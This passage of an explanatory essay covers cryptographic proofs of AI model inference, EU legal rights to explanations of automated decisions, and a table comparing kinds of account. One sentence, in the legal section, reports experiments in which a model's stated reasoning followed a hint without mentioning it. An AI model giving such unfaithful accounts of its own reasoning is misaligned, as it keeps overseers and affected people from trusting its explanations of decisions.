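1. The prover claims that the total is 9 and sends 7x + 1 as the formula for g(x, 0) + g(x, 1). The checker adds its values at x = 0 and x = 1, which are 1 and 8, and gets 9 as expected.
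2. The checker picks a random number for x, say 5. At x = 5 the prover's formula gives 36, so g(5, 0) + g(5, 1) should be 36. The prover sends 16y + 10 as the formula for g(5, y). Its values at 0 and 1 are 10 and 26, which do add up to 36.
3. The checker picks a random number for y, say 4, and the new formula gives 74. The checker then works out g(5, 4) directly, also gets 74, and accepts the claim.

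A prover who claimed a total of 10 would have to send a false formula in the first round, because the true one adds up to 9. Two different straight lines cross at most once, so the false formula would almost certainly disagree with the true one at a random x. The prover would then have to defend another false total in the next round, and the checker's own calculation at the end would expose the false claim. With 40 variables, the total has about a trillion terms, but the checker needs only 40 rounds and one calculation with the original formula.

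To prove what a neural network did, the prover starts from the output and uses such steps to turn a claim about each layer into a claim about the layer before it, until only claims about the input and the weights are left. The company has already published a commitment, which is a short string computed from the weights, and it could not produce the same string from different weights. The checker can therefore confirm, without having a copy of the weights, that the company used them. The prover also replaces the checker's random choices with numbers computed from its own earlier messages, so the exchange becomes a single file that anyone can check later.

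Such a proof is succinct if its size and checking time grow more slowly than the computation it covers, as *zkLLMPoT* (2026) explains. Some proofs are also zero-knowledge, meaning they reveal nothing about the weights beyond the claim being proved. *zkLLMPoT* describes proofs that a model with committed weights achieves a stated score on public texts, so an auditor can confirm the score without running the model.

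### The cost of proving a model's output

These proofs have recently become practical for fairly large models. In *Sable*, Solberg (2026) proved the output of Qwen2.5-32B, an open model with 32 billion weights, for a text of 4,096 tokens. The proof took 92.5 seconds on one graphics chip and cost about 6.4 cents. Across three models of similar size, proving took 41 to 50 times as long as running the model.

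Checking the Qwen2.5 proof took 19 seconds on a single core of an ordinary processor. Running the model takes about two seconds on the graphics chip, so someone with the chip and the weights could rerun it faster than they could check the proof. Without the chip, the run would take over 40 minutes on one core at 100 billion operations per second, because it needs about 2.6 × 10¹⁴ operations.

The method has other drawbacks. The file is about 135 megabytes, and it isn't zero-knowledge, so a company that issued many proofs would eventually leak its weights. The proof also covers a version of the model that uses only whole numbers, to avoid differences in rounding. The two versions rank the same next token highest at 86.3% of positions.

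Other systems make different compromises. Anthropic's FlashProve, which Solberg compares with Sable, hides the weights and handles a model with 400 billion weights, about 16 billion of them active for any token, but by default each proof covers only one token. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) aims to prove responses from models as companies normally run them, including random sampling. One proof for a model with 0.6 billion weights took 450 seconds on graphics chips.

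*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) proposes a check that takes milliseconds, whereas an older system, zkLLM, took 388 seconds to prove a run of a model with seven billion weights. The new check is faster because the company commits to all of the network's activity but then reveals only the values along one path through it, so a single check can miss a change somewhere else.

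A succinct proof lets people check the result of an irreducible computation without repeating it. The prover still has to do the whole computation and then much more work to build the proof, but only one party has to do this. If somebody ran Rule 30 for a billion rows and built a proof, everyone else could confirm the colour of the middle cell with far less work, even if there is no shortcut for finding it.

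The checker still doesn't learn why the result came out as it did, just as Lean's acceptance of the Riemann hypothesis proof left mathematicians without a reason. If a biased model refuses someone a loan, the bank can give a valid proof that this model made the decision. The proof would help establish responsibility, because the bank couldn't later claim to have used a different model, but it wouldn't explain the refusal to the applicant.

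### What the law requires

European law gives some people a right to know the reason for an automated decision about them. In an Austrian case, a mobile phone company refused a customer known as CK a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment had rated her credit as poor. Dun & Bradstreet Austria, which made the assessment, then sent her information suggesting that her credit was good. Data protection law entitled her to "meaningful information about the logic involved", and an Austrian court asked what that meant.

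The EU's Court of Justice ruled in February 2025 that the company must describe "the procedure and principles actually applied" in using her data to reach the result (quoted in datenschutz-notizen). Handing over the algorithm would not be enough, because an algorithm is neither concise nor easy to understand. The court suggested that a company could instead tell people how much different personal data would have changed the result.

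This is a counterfactual comparison of the kind Woodward requires, and for a credit score it takes very little computation. The company changes one item of data and runs the program again. It doesn't need a shortcut or an understanding of every weight.

The word "actually" sets a stricter requirement. According to Mondaq, the court held that Dun & Bradstreet must also explain the difference between the real assessment and the one it had reported to CK, so a plausible account is not enough. A company that relied on a language model's own account of its decision could have trouble meeting this requirement. In experiments by Macar and colleagues, a model's reasoning followed a hint without mentioning it.

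Article 86 of the AI Act adds a second right, to an explanation of decisions that significantly affect a person and are based on the output of a high-risk AI system, in areas such as employment, education and credit. The organisation using the system must explain "the role of the AI system" and "the main elements of the decision taken" (AI Act Service Desk, *Article 86*). The right applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide it.

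Article 86 formally took effect on 2 August 2026, but it does not bind anyone yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026) postponed the rules that define high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for the uses that Article 86 covers. As the European Commission had explained in a presentation on the proposal (Council of the EU, *Omnibus VII*, 2025), no system counts as high-risk until those rules apply, so nobody has to give the explanation that Article 86 requires.

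Even then, the amended Act applies to high-risk systems already on the market before that date only if their design later changes significantly. Those meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. A private lender could therefore keep using an old scoring system without owing anyone an explanation under Article 86, but data protection law might still require one.

Rao defines an explanation as a simple function that reproduces the system's behaviour, and neither law requires one. Rao's theorem and Wolfram's doubts about full explanations therefore don't show that companies cannot comply with either law.

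### Objections to a right to an explanation

A company can choose which counterfactual to report. Suppose a lender gives one point for every €1,000 of income, deducts five for each missed payment, adds three for certain postcodes, and approves anyone with at least 25 points. An applicant with an income of €28,000, one missed payment and a postcode that earns no points gets 23. They would have got the loan with €2,000 more income, no missed payment, or a postcode that earns points. All three statements are true, but a lender that mentions only income would hide the effect of the postcode, which is the most likely of the three to reveal discrimination.

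BEUC's *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) argues that explanations under Article 86 must let people challenge decisions effectively. BEUC, a federation of European consumer organisations, had campaigned for the right to an explanation. The lender's answer about income would fail this standard, although it might pass as one of the "main elements of the decision".

Lilian Edwards and Michael Veale argued more broadly in 2017 that a right to an explanation may give only an appearance of control, because most people lack the time and expertise to use such rights. An explanation of one decision also can't reveal a pattern across thousands. To find such a pattern, an auditor has to compare many applicants, which is closer to event attribution than to explaining one case. Neither right would have helped investigators of the Flash Crash, because no single decision about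 a person caused it.

### Choosing an account for a purpose

These accounts work best together. A bank could prove which model it used, rerun the model with different data to find out what mattered, and enforce a fixed limit on what the model can do. The table compares the main kinds of account by what they let a person do.

| Kind of account | Predict | Intervene | Verify | Assign responsibility |
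|:---|:---|:---|:---|:---|
| Large-scale law, such as a climate average | Averages and trends, rarely single events | By changing overall conditions | Against new observations | Rarely, for a single event |
| Counterfactual comparison | How changing one factor would shift the outcome or its probability | By changing the factors that matter | Only if the model or rerun is reliable | Often, though shares may not add up |
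| Goal | The outcome, if the system is capable enough | By changing the goal or the incentives | Poorly, since many goals fit the same behaviour | To whoever chose the goal, if the system learned it |
| Mechanism | New cases, if the residual is small | By changing a particular part | By altering parts and observing the effect | By tracing a fault to a part |
| Invariant | What can never happen | By building in the limits one wants | By proof, for every run | To whoever guaranteed the property, if it fails |
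| Checked result | Nothing new | No | That a given program produced a given output | By establishing who ran what |
| Rerun | Only if it finishes before the original | By trial and error | By repeating the whole computation | Only when compared with altered reruns |
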